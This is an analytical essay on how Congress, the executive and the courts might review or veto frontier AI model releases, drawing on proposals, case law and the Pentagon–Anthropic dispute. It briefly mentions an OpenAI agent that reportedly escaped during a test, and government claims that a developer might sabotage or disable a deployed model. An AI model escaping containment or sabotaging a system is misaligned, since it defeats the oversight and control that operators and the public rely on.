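The most detailed proposal for Congress to vote on individual AI systems concerns the government's own use of them. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), published by the legal research group LawAI, proposes that Congress choose "Protected Use Cases" in which officials may not use advanced AI without Congress's explicit permission. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military inside the United States.

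Suppose the FBI wanted an AI system called Heron to search camera footage, mortgage applications and purchased data for signs of crime, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. The president would send Congress a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and who could use it. After negotiations, Congress would pass an ordinary law allowing that deployment, perhaps with an expiry date. The FBI could test Heron without this approval, and narrow AI systems would have approval in advance. Officials who knowingly broke the rule would face civil and criminal penalties, as would companies that knowingly helped them.

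O'Keefe argues that a president who wants to persecute opponents needs thousands of soldiers, agents and prosecutors, some of whom will refuse or reveal the plan. AI might replace these people, and a model built to obey would do neither. The Senate already confirms department heads, and if one AI system did most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as who was in charge. O'Keefe also argues that general rules wouldn't be enough, because a clever system could find gaps in them, and that Congress can judge a particular system more easily than it can foresee every possible one.

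O'Keefe concedes that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and that giving it more to do might stop the government from using valuable tools. That could happen, since 41 senators could usually block a deployment. But a required vote makes more sense for government deployments than for commercial releases. Government deployments would be far less frequent, investigators could keep using their existing methods while they waited, and the executive can't reliably check itself. The proposal offers less protection when the president's party has large majorities in both houses.

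The Center for American Progress suggests "potential congressional overrides" when the executive restricts a company's model, whatever legal authority it has used, along with disclosure and access to courts. After *Chadha*, an override that works like the arms sale rules would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and a president who has just restricted a model is unlikely to sign. An override could also come too late, since Anthropic's models were back in service after nineteen days, before a 30-day review would have finished.

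Congress could make the override much stronger by having restrictions lapse after, say, 60 days unless both houses voted to continue them. The president could then act quickly in an emergency but would need majorities in both houses to keep a model off the market for long. But a dangerous model might return to the market because Congress was too busy or divided to vote, so the law should guarantee a vote before the deadline.

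### Would legislators decide well?

A vote in Congress would give the public more of a say than a decision by a company or an unelected official. Polls suggest that Americans want more public control of AI but aren't confident that the government can provide it. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58% of respondents were more concerned that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more concerned that it would go too far. Asked how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, 62% said not too much or none.

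In spring 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing those rules. Eighty per cent preferred to keep the rules and 9% preferred speed. The question combined safety with data security, which many people might want for its own sake. Neither organisation asked in these questions whether legislators, an agency or a company should decide about an individual model. Lau and colleagues report that in an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choices. Some of those voters may have been thinking mainly about their electricity bills.

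Legislators also have to give reasons in public, or at least vote in public. Voters could see who had supported Heron's release, whereas they still can't read the framework that the White House finished in August. A statute is harder to undo than an executive order, but a president can decline to enforce a statute. In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, as part of a package that the Senate approved 79 to 18. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, but President Trump postponed enforcing it for the rest of the year while he sought a deal.

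Congress could fix its shortage of technical expertise. It closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with majority staff, minority staff and some shared experts. It would check tests done by companies and agencies, run some of its own, and have secure rooms where members could try out a system. Members could then get advice from people who didn't work for the company or the president. But the office would compete with CAISI for scarce specialists, so a small team that interpreted other people's results would be more realistic than another testing laboratory.

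Congress's slowness is harder to fix. On 29 September 2026, when the heads of AI companies came to the White House to sign the accord, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). The new Congress may be more active, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' powers.

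A vote on a single model would also attract intense lobbying. If a month's delay cost Heron's developer $640 million, the company could spend $50 million persuading Congress to avoid it and still save far more than it spent. Its competitors would have reasons to lobby for a delay. Companies lobby over general rules too, but a rule that applies to all of them leaves less room for one company to buy an advantage.

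Party conflict would probably do the most damage. If one party saw Heron's developer as a friend and the other as an enemy, many members would vote without looking at the test results. Justice Lewis Powell's separate opinion in *Chadha* objected to Congress deciding the rights of particular people without the rules and procedures that bind a court. A vote on one company's product raises much the same objection. Congress has a stronger case for setting the acceptable level of risk, or voting on a whole category such as open-weight models above a certain capability, because members who write such a rule don't know exactly which companies it will help.

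### Telling legislators before the decision

Companies don't need a new law to consult legislators, and several have begun talking to them. In March 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark met privately with members of the House Homeland Security Committee from both parties and discussed security, including how competitors copy advanced models (Thomas, *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit*, 2026). In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the same committee's staff on their newest models in separate classified sessions (Anews, *OpenAI, Anthropic brief US House Committee over new AI models*, 2026).

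That April briefing came sixteen days after Anthropic announced its decision to restrict Mythos. Anthropic had briefed senior federal officials before the announcement, according to an opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) by Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. The committee's staff therefore received useful information about Mythos, but too late to influence the original decision.

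OpenAI started earlier with its next models. In July, Sam Altman planned to brief the administration and members of Congress on them, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). He then met lawmakers privately. Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'* reports that he also faced questions about the OpenAI agent that had escaped during a test. Members at least had a chance to respond before the release, but neither they nor OpenAI said whether the company changed anything as a result.

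Early briefings can be valuable even if legislators have no power over the release. A member who knows that rural water companies in her state run old software might ask for those companies to be among Heron's first users, so that they can find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do. Briefings would also help legislators understand the technology better when they write laws. After watching a demonstration of models without their safeguards in April, Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called it "very scary" and said that AI needed guardrails.

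Briefings are also a form of lobbying. Clark's meeting took place while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court and campaigning for tighter limits on sharing technology with China. The dispute came up only briefly, according to Thomas, but a company that regularly gives members interesting information in private will find it easier to get their attention on other subjects. It can also choose which results to present, and members often won't be able to tell what it left out.

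Consulting legislators is more than a courtesy if their answers can change the decision and others can later check whether they did. Heron's developer could promise to brief the leading Republican and Democrat on the relevant committees 45 days before release. It would give them its worst test results as well as its best, and let them question an outside evaluator without the company present. They would have two weeks to send written concerns. The company would promise not to release Heron until it had replied to each concern, saying what it had changed or why it had refused. It would also publish the exchange without the classified parts.

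*Chadha* would not prevent this, because the company would be binding itself. The promise would still be easy to break, like Anthropic's earlier promise to pause. Legislators could discourage companies from breaking it by holding a public hearing whenever a company ignored a serious concern, and by subpoenaing documents if they thought it had hidden something.

The company would have to keep the group small. A leak about Heron's hacking abilities could help attackers, and a leak about its release date could move share prices. Members of Congress may not legally trade on such information, but each additional person briefed makes a leak more likely. American law deals with a similar problem in intelligence by letting the president, in extraordinary circumstances, limit advance notice of a covert operation to eight congressional leaders, four from each party. Those eight can object, but they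 can't stop the operation, and secrecy makes it difficult for them to consult experts or tell voters what they know. Heron's developer could make it easier to get expert advice by letting each member bring a technical adviser with a security clearance.

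## Does involving the government protect developers or constrain them?

A company that shows Heron to officials gives up some freedom, but it may get something in return, such as a defence against lawsuits or a rule that also binds its competitors. The same law can therefore both protect and constrain a developer. For example, American courts have tended to block lawsuits over an approved product when the law stopped the company from changing it.

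### When approval blocks a lawsuit

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure stated on the label. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer under New York law, arguing that it had designed and labelled the catheter badly. But the FDA had approved the catheter, and a 1976 statute stops states from imposing medical device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Court held that the ordinary duties juries enforce in negligence cases count as state requirements, so the Riegels lost.

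Full approval blocked lawsuits because it was demanding. FDA staff spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application, and afterwards the manufacturer needed permission for any change that affected safety. The Court contrasted this with a quicker route for devices that are substantially equivalent to ones already exempt from full approval. That route doesn't block lawsuits, because the agency checks whether the device is equivalent rather than whether it is safe. In 2005 the FDA let 3,148 devices onto the market this way and fully approved only 32.

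In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's approval of a drug's label did not protect Wyeth, the manufacturer, from a patient's lawsuit. Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug that entered an artery. A jury found the label's warning inadequate and awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced because she had already settled with the clinic. The Supreme Court let the verdict stand because FDA rules allowed a manufacturer to strengthen a warning before seeking approval, and because Congress had not written a clause overriding state requirements for drugs, as it had for medical devices.

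In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court followed *Riegel* in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, and a jury had awarded him more than $1 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved that label, the manufacturer couldn't lawfully change it on its own, and the pesticide statute has a clause much like the one for devices. Durnell lost 7–2. According to National Law Review's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims*, the dissenters thought his claim enforced the federal ban on misleading labels without adding to it.

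Suppose Congress required approval for frontier models and copied the medical device clause that bars states from adding to federal requirements. Criminals then use one of these models to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer, arguing that the model's safeguards were too weak. If the agency had approved those safeguards, the suit would probably fail. The hospital would have a better chance if the developer had released an update without permission or switched off a monitor that the approval required, because the hospital would then be enforcing the federal rule instead of adding to it.

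The device rules' ban on unapproved changes would suit AI badly, because a developer should fix a jailbreak within hours of its discovery. Congress could let developers strengthen safeguards and report the change afterwards, as drug companies can when they strengthen warnings. Under the reasoning in *Wyeth*, though, a developer with that freedom might be liable for failing to use it.

Blocking lawsuits would also weaken a developer's incentive to do more than the agency requires. Suppose Heron has a 5% chance of contributing to a $10 billion cyberattack, and a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance to 2%. The safeguard would reduce the expected harm by $300 million, so a company that expected to pay for the damage would buy it. A company with immunity would save $100 million by leaving it out, unless the agency required it.

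Neither of the two companies with detailed proposals asks for that kind of immunity. Anthropic writes that compliance with a federal scheme should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption against liability under state law. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for narrower ones. If Congress agrees with them, it should state plainly that victims can still sue. In *Riegel*, the word "requirement" was enough to stop a lawsuit, and a bill that bars states from imposing "requirements" on frontier developers could do the same by accident.

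No such clause covers the voluntary reviews of 2026. A White House statement that reviewed models were safe from lawsuits would probably give developers little protection. Before *Wyeth*, the FDA declared in the introduction to a regulation that state lawsuits over drug warnings threatened its work. The Court gave this no weight, partly because the agency had never invited public comment on the question.

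### Consultation can help either side in court

When officials examine a model but leave the decision to the company, the company remains responsible for what happens, and both sides in a later lawsuit can use the record of the review.

Suppose CAISI warns that Heron can attack hospital software and recommends three safeguards. The developer adopts two and rejects the third because it would slow Heron down for paying customers. Criminals then use Heron to attack a hospital, which the third safeguard would have prevented. If the hospital sues, the developer can show that it sought expert advice and followed most of it, but the hospital can show that the developer knew about the danger, knew how to reduce it and put speed first. In many states, a jury can add punitive damages if it finds that a company consciously disregarded a known danger.

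*Wyeth* shows how such a record can both help and hurt a company. The trial judge told the jurors that they could consider the company's compliance with FDA rules, but that compliance didn't prove the warning was adequate. In 1988 the company had sent the FDA a revised warning that the agency had suggested, and in 1996 the FDA told it to keep the existing wording. This history helped the company, but the record also contained at least 20 reports of similar amputations since the 1960s, and the trial court found no evidence that the company had earnestly tried to get a stronger warning.

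If a developer refuses a government review, its own test results and internal messages might still prove that it knew of the danger, and a jury might wonder why it turned down free help. The developer is better off accepting the review, answering each recommendation in writing and giving technical reasons for any it rejects. If the findings are classified, however, the government may keep them out of court, and a careful developer could lose its best evidence.

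The Cato Institute expects the audits under the September accord to help courts distinguish recklessness from an accident. It also notes that the accord leaves open whether a good audit would protect a company from government action. Signing may have created a new legal risk for the companies, because the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks a public promise.

### Sharing the blame and knowing the rules

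A review can protect a company's reputation even if it gives no legal defence. If Heron caused harm, the developer could point out that officials had tested the model and raised no objection. Officials may resist this, as the White House did when it denied that it had given permission for GPT-5.6.

Sharing the blame creates a risk for the public. An official who approved Heron in March may be slow to admit in June that the approval was a mistake, and the company will have no reason to push for that admission. A law could reduce this problem by having one office grant approvals and a different office decide whether to withdraw them.

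A compulsory rule also protects executives who want to be careful. Directors who hold Heron back voluntarily have to explain the lost income to shareholders, but if the law requires the delay, they can say they had no choice. Competitors would face the same delay, so Heron's developer wouldn't lose the $8 billion of business that it might lose to a rival by waiting alone. The most cautious company in a market may therefore benefit from a rule that its competitors dislike.

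Five Democratic members of the U.S. Senate (2026) argued in an August letter that predictable rules also have commercial value. They warned that if the government might restrict American models at any time based on unpublished requirements, customers would avoid building them into important systems and might choose Chinese ones. They noted that shares in one Chinese AI developer roughly doubled after the June order against Anthropic. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that customers switched. But a bank choosing a model for the next five years has good reason to care whether it could lose access without warning.

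The senators wanted a public framework set out in statute, along with notice to companies, a chance to submit technical evidence, deadlines and a way to appeal. These measures would let a company plan for a review, but wouldn't make the review more lenient.

### Permission to work with competitors

Only a government can give companies legal permission to coordinate. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by 60 days, they would be restricting supply together, and a court might not accept safety as a justification. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that banning competitive bids among engineers would keep buildings safe.

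Sharing information about threats carries much less legal risk. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to break the law. OpenAI's June blueprint sought "legal certainty" for developers to share threat intelligence, evaluation methods, lessons from incidents and best practices, but didn't include delaying releases in that list. In September Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, went further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He said OpenAI would work with other laboratories on voluntary standards with or without government support.

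Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that competitors have since agreed, under the White House accord, to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. The president's signature doesn't exempt those meetings from antitrust law, and state attorneys general and private companies can bring their own cases. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled that oil companies couldn't defend a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had knowingly gone along with it.

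The Defense Production Act already lets companies cooperate under a government-supervised agreement and use that agreement as a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement for medical supplies during the pandemic. A version for AI could let developers agree on tests, safeguards and the conditions for a pause, with officials present, but forbid them to discuss prices or customers. It should expire unless Congress renews it, because companies that can legally agree to slow down could use that power to protect their profits.

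The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that companies using the antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety be required to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. This would spread some of the benefits to smaller firms. But it would make cooperation on safety depend on a kind of release that nobody can reverse, and a company with good reasons to keep its weights private might decide not to cooperate. It would be better to judge each release on its own risks.

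### What a delay costs

The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to customers the day after they ended. OpenAI waited 13 days to release GPT-5.6 widely. Neither company appears to have published what its interruption cost, and the senators' letter gives no dollar figure.

In the Heron example, a two-week delay costs $300 million, or about $21 million a day. At that rate, a 19-day interruption would cost about $410 million and a 13-day one about $280 million. The real losses could have been quite different. Many Anthropic customers could use an older Claude model while they waited, which limited the damage. But withdrawing a model usually does more damage than delaying one, because customers have already built products on it.

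Short delays also matter because models don't stay new for long. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely in late June, and GPT-6 Astra was out by 9 September. The delay took up more than a sixth of the time GPT-5.6 would have been the company's newest model.

Delays in releasing a model also affect customers. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Fenwick, point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the wait can exceed the 30 days in the June order because a trusted-partner stage usually follows the review. If the new model fixes a security flaw, customers remain exposed to it for longer. Most businesses face the same delay, so it doesn't give any of them an advantage unless some get early access as trusted partners.

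Paperwork would cost much less than delay. If reviewing Heron took 1,200 hours, as a medical device did, and each hour cost $300, the review would cost $360,000, about as much as 24 minutes of delay. Even if preparing the application cost the developer 50 times as much, that $18 million would still be less than the cost of one day's delay.

Refusal could cost the developer more than either. If the agency wrongly refused 5% of safe models and releasing Heron would earn $10 billion, the developer's expected loss would be $500 million. When the FDA refuses approval, it tells some manufacturers what they must do to win it. If an AI agency did the same, a refusal would often become a longer delay, after which the model would be released with better safeguards.

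The developer also has to reveal secrets. A device manufacturer gives the FDA a full description of the product's components and how it makes them, and the equivalent for Heron might include its training methods. Anthropic's proposal would let companies remove trade secrets from public reports and would bar evaluators from copying or disclosing details such as a model's architecture, size or cost. The greatest danger is theft of the model's parameters. Reviewers can avoid most of this risk by testing Heron on the developer's own servers, though this makes them more dependent on the company.

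Finally, a company that depends on officials' goodwill has to avoid offending them. The Fenwick lawyers report concerns that the administration could use its role in choosing early users against companies it disliked, and the Cato Institute complains that nothing in the accord limits how the government may enforce it. This constraint is hard to measure, because a company may respond by avoiding public criticism of the government as well as by changing its models.

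### Do large companies gain?

Critics often say that the largest developers favour regulation because it keeps competitors out. When Amodei proposed letting the government block dangerous models, Axios's *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance.

The unpublished federal framework is the best evidence for this concern. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. In September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked President Trump to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy disadvantages smaller laboratories and could let the largest companies gain too much influence over their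 regulators. The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for less regulation, and Public Citizen, which usually wants more. The same month, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework under freedom of information law.

*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that secrecy about government review favors established developers. A new competitor may have to guess which models the government will review, and investors may not want to fund a launch that officials could postpone for unknown reasons. This applies mainly to companies close to the frontier, because a start-up building a modest medical chatbot will not face review.

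Laws with published thresholds treat small companies much better. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers with large AI revenue or spending, and Lehane wants federal rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories. Both proposals would cover the incumbents, which is hard to reconcile with the accusation that Anthropic and OpenAI want rules only for their competitors.

Requiring approval could still help incumbents in other ways. An established developer can sell its existing models while a new one waits for approval. A start-up with a single model and costs of $30 million a month would spend $60 million during a 60-day review before it earned anything. The $18 million application would be a minor expense for a large company but would take more than a third of the annual revenue of a company that brings in $50 million.

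When Congress introduced approval for medical devices in 1976, it let many existing devices stay on the market, which gave their makers an advantage. A quicker route for new devices equivalent to those already on sale reduced that advantage. An AI agency could likewise let a newcomer skip most of a review by showing that its model was no more dangerous than one already on sale. This would be fair to competitors and save the agency time. But it would be unsafe for an open-weight release if the existing model was safe only because its developer could monitor users and withdraw access.

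### Open-weight developers

The August framework exempts open-weight models, so their developers have so far had neither the review nor whatever protection it offers. If Congress ended that exemption, approval would constrain them more than it would constrain developers of closed models.

A closed version of Heron could win approval partly because its developer promised to watch for abuse and block dangerous users. An open-weight developer can't make those promises, so the agency would probably refuse some open models that it would approve if they were closed. These refusals would reflect a real difference in risk rather than a bias against small firms, but they would still affect small firms and universities, which depend on open models.

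Approval would also protect an open-weight developer less. The ruling in *Riegel* covers a device in the form the FDA approved. If someone stripped the safeguards from an open-weight Heron and used the altered copy in an attack, a victim could argue that the approval didn't cover it. The developer would reply that someone else had made the dangerous change, and courts would have to decide whether the developer should have expected it.

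Foreign competition makes these drawbacks more serious. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models. If American developers had to wait for approval, their users could switch to a Chinese model within minutes. The same report cites an AISI finding that the best open Chinese models trail closed frontier models by only four to seven months on hacking tasks, so refusing an American release might not delay access to similar capabilities for long.

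Lehane writes that most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier, and that safety rules shouldn't become a way of regulating open weights. A threshold based on measured capability would exempt those models. Unlike an exemption for all open-weight models, it would still cover the rare open model that matched the frontier.

### Altman's position from 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman's statements show that a company can treat government testing very differently from government approval. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Under his proposal, the agency could revoke licences and make companies meet safety standards.

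In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Sam Altman at a hearing what would happen to America's position in AI if the country adopted a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". Cruz had described the system in unfavourable terms, and Altman supported some federal regulation at the same hearing, so his answer doesn't prove that he opposed every form of licensing. Even so, he had moved a long way from his earlier proposal for a licensing agency.

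OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, a company document rather than Altman's personal testimony, combines parts of both positions. It would make government evaluation compulsory for the most capable models but would not let the evaluator approve or block a release. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* says the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems. In September Lehane called for mandatory national requirements and endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had declined to endorse. He said the company had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

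OpenAI therefore now accepts more compulsory regulation than Altman did in 2025, but less government power over releases than he proposed in 2023. The blueprint would leave the company with the final decision on releases and most of the legal responsibility. The 2023 licence would have given that decision to an agency, and might have reduced the company's liability if Congress had added a clause like the one at issue in *Riegel*.

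### Which forms protect and which constrain

| Form of involvement | Protection for the developer | Constraint on the developer | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | A record that it was open about the model | Some paperwork and disclosure | A mild constraint |
| Consultation, or review without a veto | Evidence of care, and help finding weaknesses | Possible delay, and evidence of what it knew | Mixed |
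| Informal approval, as with GPT-5.6 | Some political cover | Delay under unclear rules | Mostly a constraint |
| Stop order | Assurance that officials can also halt a reckless rival | Sudden loss of a product | Mostly a constraint |
| Approval that leaves lawsuits possible | Evidence of care, and the same wait for rivals | Delay, disclosure and possible refusal | Mostly a constraint |
| Approval that blocks lawsuits | A strong legal defence | The same, plus limits on changing the model | Strong in both directions |
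| Antitrust permission | Freedom to cooperate on safety | Supervision of the companies' meetings | Mostly protection |

The details of the law can change these results. A developer's liability depends more on whether the law preempts state claims than on whether it uses the word "approval". A fixed deadline lets a company plan for the delay, and published criteria give newcomers the same chance to plan as incumbents. A rule that covers all the leading developers protects each of them from being undercut, while a rule that covers only one mainly helps its rivals.

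Informal approval is the worst arrangement for a developer. The developer may have to wait as though it needed a licence, but if the model later causes harm, it has no licence to show the court. A statute with clear criteria, short deadlines, a right to appeal and narrow permission to cooperate would give developers much of the protection they can reasonably ask for, without having to take away victims' right to sue.

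## What would keep a government veto from being abused?

An official who can stop Heron's release can use that power for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose the developer's chief executive has criticised the president. The official could hold Heron back as punishment, approve a rival's equally capable model first, or hint that Heron would pass if it described the president's policies more favourably. In each case the official could blame Heron's hacking ability, and if the tests were classified, outsiders couldn't check that claim.

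The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples of abuse under the unpublished federal framework. Shortly before an election, the White House could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model as a "trusted partner" but exclude the Democratic National Committee. A president could also block one company's model and approve one from a competitor in which his family had invested. The government did act against a leading developer in February 2026 after a public disagreement, and courts have since differed over whether that action was legal.

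### The Pentagon and Anthropic

That dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's model Claude after buying it. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare but gave up most of its other restrictions.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) describes what happened next. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's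 technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The government had never before applied such a label to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The government's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract and is now vice chair of the White House's task force on super intelligence. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that it wanted a role in approving operations, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. The first claim would have been alarming if true, but Anthropic gave the court evidence that it can't reach a model once the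 Pentagon has installed it, and the government's lawyers stopped defending the claim. They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version. The Pentagon already had some protection against that, because it tests each version and decides whether to install it.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The officials' stated fear was hard to believe because Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but couldn't use national security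 as an excuse to punish a critic.

The law in that case, which Congress passed in 2010, already contained safeguards against misuse. Officials skipped some and treated others as a formality.

| What the 2010 law or the Pentagon's own rules required | What officials did |
|---|---|
| A written finding that less intrusive measures weren't reasonably available | Hegseth signed one, but the record contains no discussion of any alternative |
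| Notice to congressional committees, explaining which alternatives the secretary had considered | Hegseth sent six identical letters without that explanation |
| A risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence | Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with Anthropic |

These requirements didn't stop Hegseth, but they gave Judge Lin a definite standard against which to judge him.

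The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Hegseth had made that designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, while the 2010 law is about an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, so it was enough that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority also decided that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its advocacy, and that the need to act quickly justified hearing the company's objections afterwards.

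Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" as expected, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. That worry is a good reason to buy a different model, because commanders need to know what their equipment will do, but a weaker reason to call the company a security risk. The Pentagon could have ended the contract instead, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The majority answered that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have damaged Anthropic's reputation just as much.

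Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. In her dissent she warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument on 13 October when it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. There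 was no sign of a decision by early December. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* explains that, until one comes, Judge Lin's injunction blocks the first designation while the second remains in force.

### How far the case applies to a release

The designations concerned procurement. Neither stopped Anthropic from releasing a model, and the public could use Claude throughout. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers told Judge Lin that even military contractors could use it for other work. Hegseth's original announcement was much closer to a market ban because it would have made thousands of companies choose between Anthropic and the military, but his lawyers conceded that no statute allowed it.

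Judges give the government more freedom when it chooses its own suppliers than when it regulates what everyone may sell, so a developer whose model the government had blocked in retaliation would have a better free speech claim than a supplier that had lost a contract. But the government would probably still ask the judges to defer to it on national security. The appeals court deferred in April, when it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. It described the harm to Anthropic as mainly financial and didn't want to manage military purchasing during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

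A company that challenges a veto in court may win too late. Judge Lin issued a temporary order 17 days after Anthropic sued, but her final ruling took 171 days and the appeals court's took 200. If the government wrongly blocked Heron for 200 days, the delay would cost its developer about $4.2 billion at the rate of $21 million a day used earlier, and the company might have a newer model to sell by then.

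### What the Constitution allows

Courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a government order that forbids speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Whether a licence for Heron would be a prior restraint depends partly on whether releasing a model counts as speech.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its parameters. It relies on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program without an export licence. A federal court agreed that his program was a form of expression. On the paper's reading, the later appeal ruling didn't cover the version of a program that only a machine can read, because that version gives instructions to a computer rather than communicating with people. Heron's parameters are closer to that version, since nobody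 can learn much by reading billions of numbers. The question is unsettled because the Supreme Court never heard the case.

People also use models to write and to find information, and Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect what the models produce. The reason for a refusal therefore matters. If officials block Heron because it can break into hospital networks, they are mostly regulating what software does. If they block it because it criticises the president, they are suppressing a viewpoint, which the First Amendment almost always forbids. A refusal because Heron explains how to make a pathogen is harder to classify, since the explanation is both information and a danger. The government would have a strong interest in stopping it, but a court would probably want proof that Heron explained more than people could already find in a library.

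Mark and Scher argue that a licensing law would survive even if models were protected speech, because courts would treat it as an "administrative" prior restraint and accept it if the procedure was fair. The Supreme Court set out such a procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court said the censor must decide within a short, fixed period, and must either grant the licence or go to court and prove the film is unprotected. The court must then rule promptly. In 1988 the Court rejected a city ordinance that let a mayor license newspaper racks with no real standard for refusing. A permit system that ignores content doesn't need all the *Freedman* safeguards, but Congress would be wise to include them for AI, since a court might treat a review of Heron's answers as a review of content.

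Classifying AI research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher think a court would treat it as a classic prior restraint, which is lawful only if publication threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

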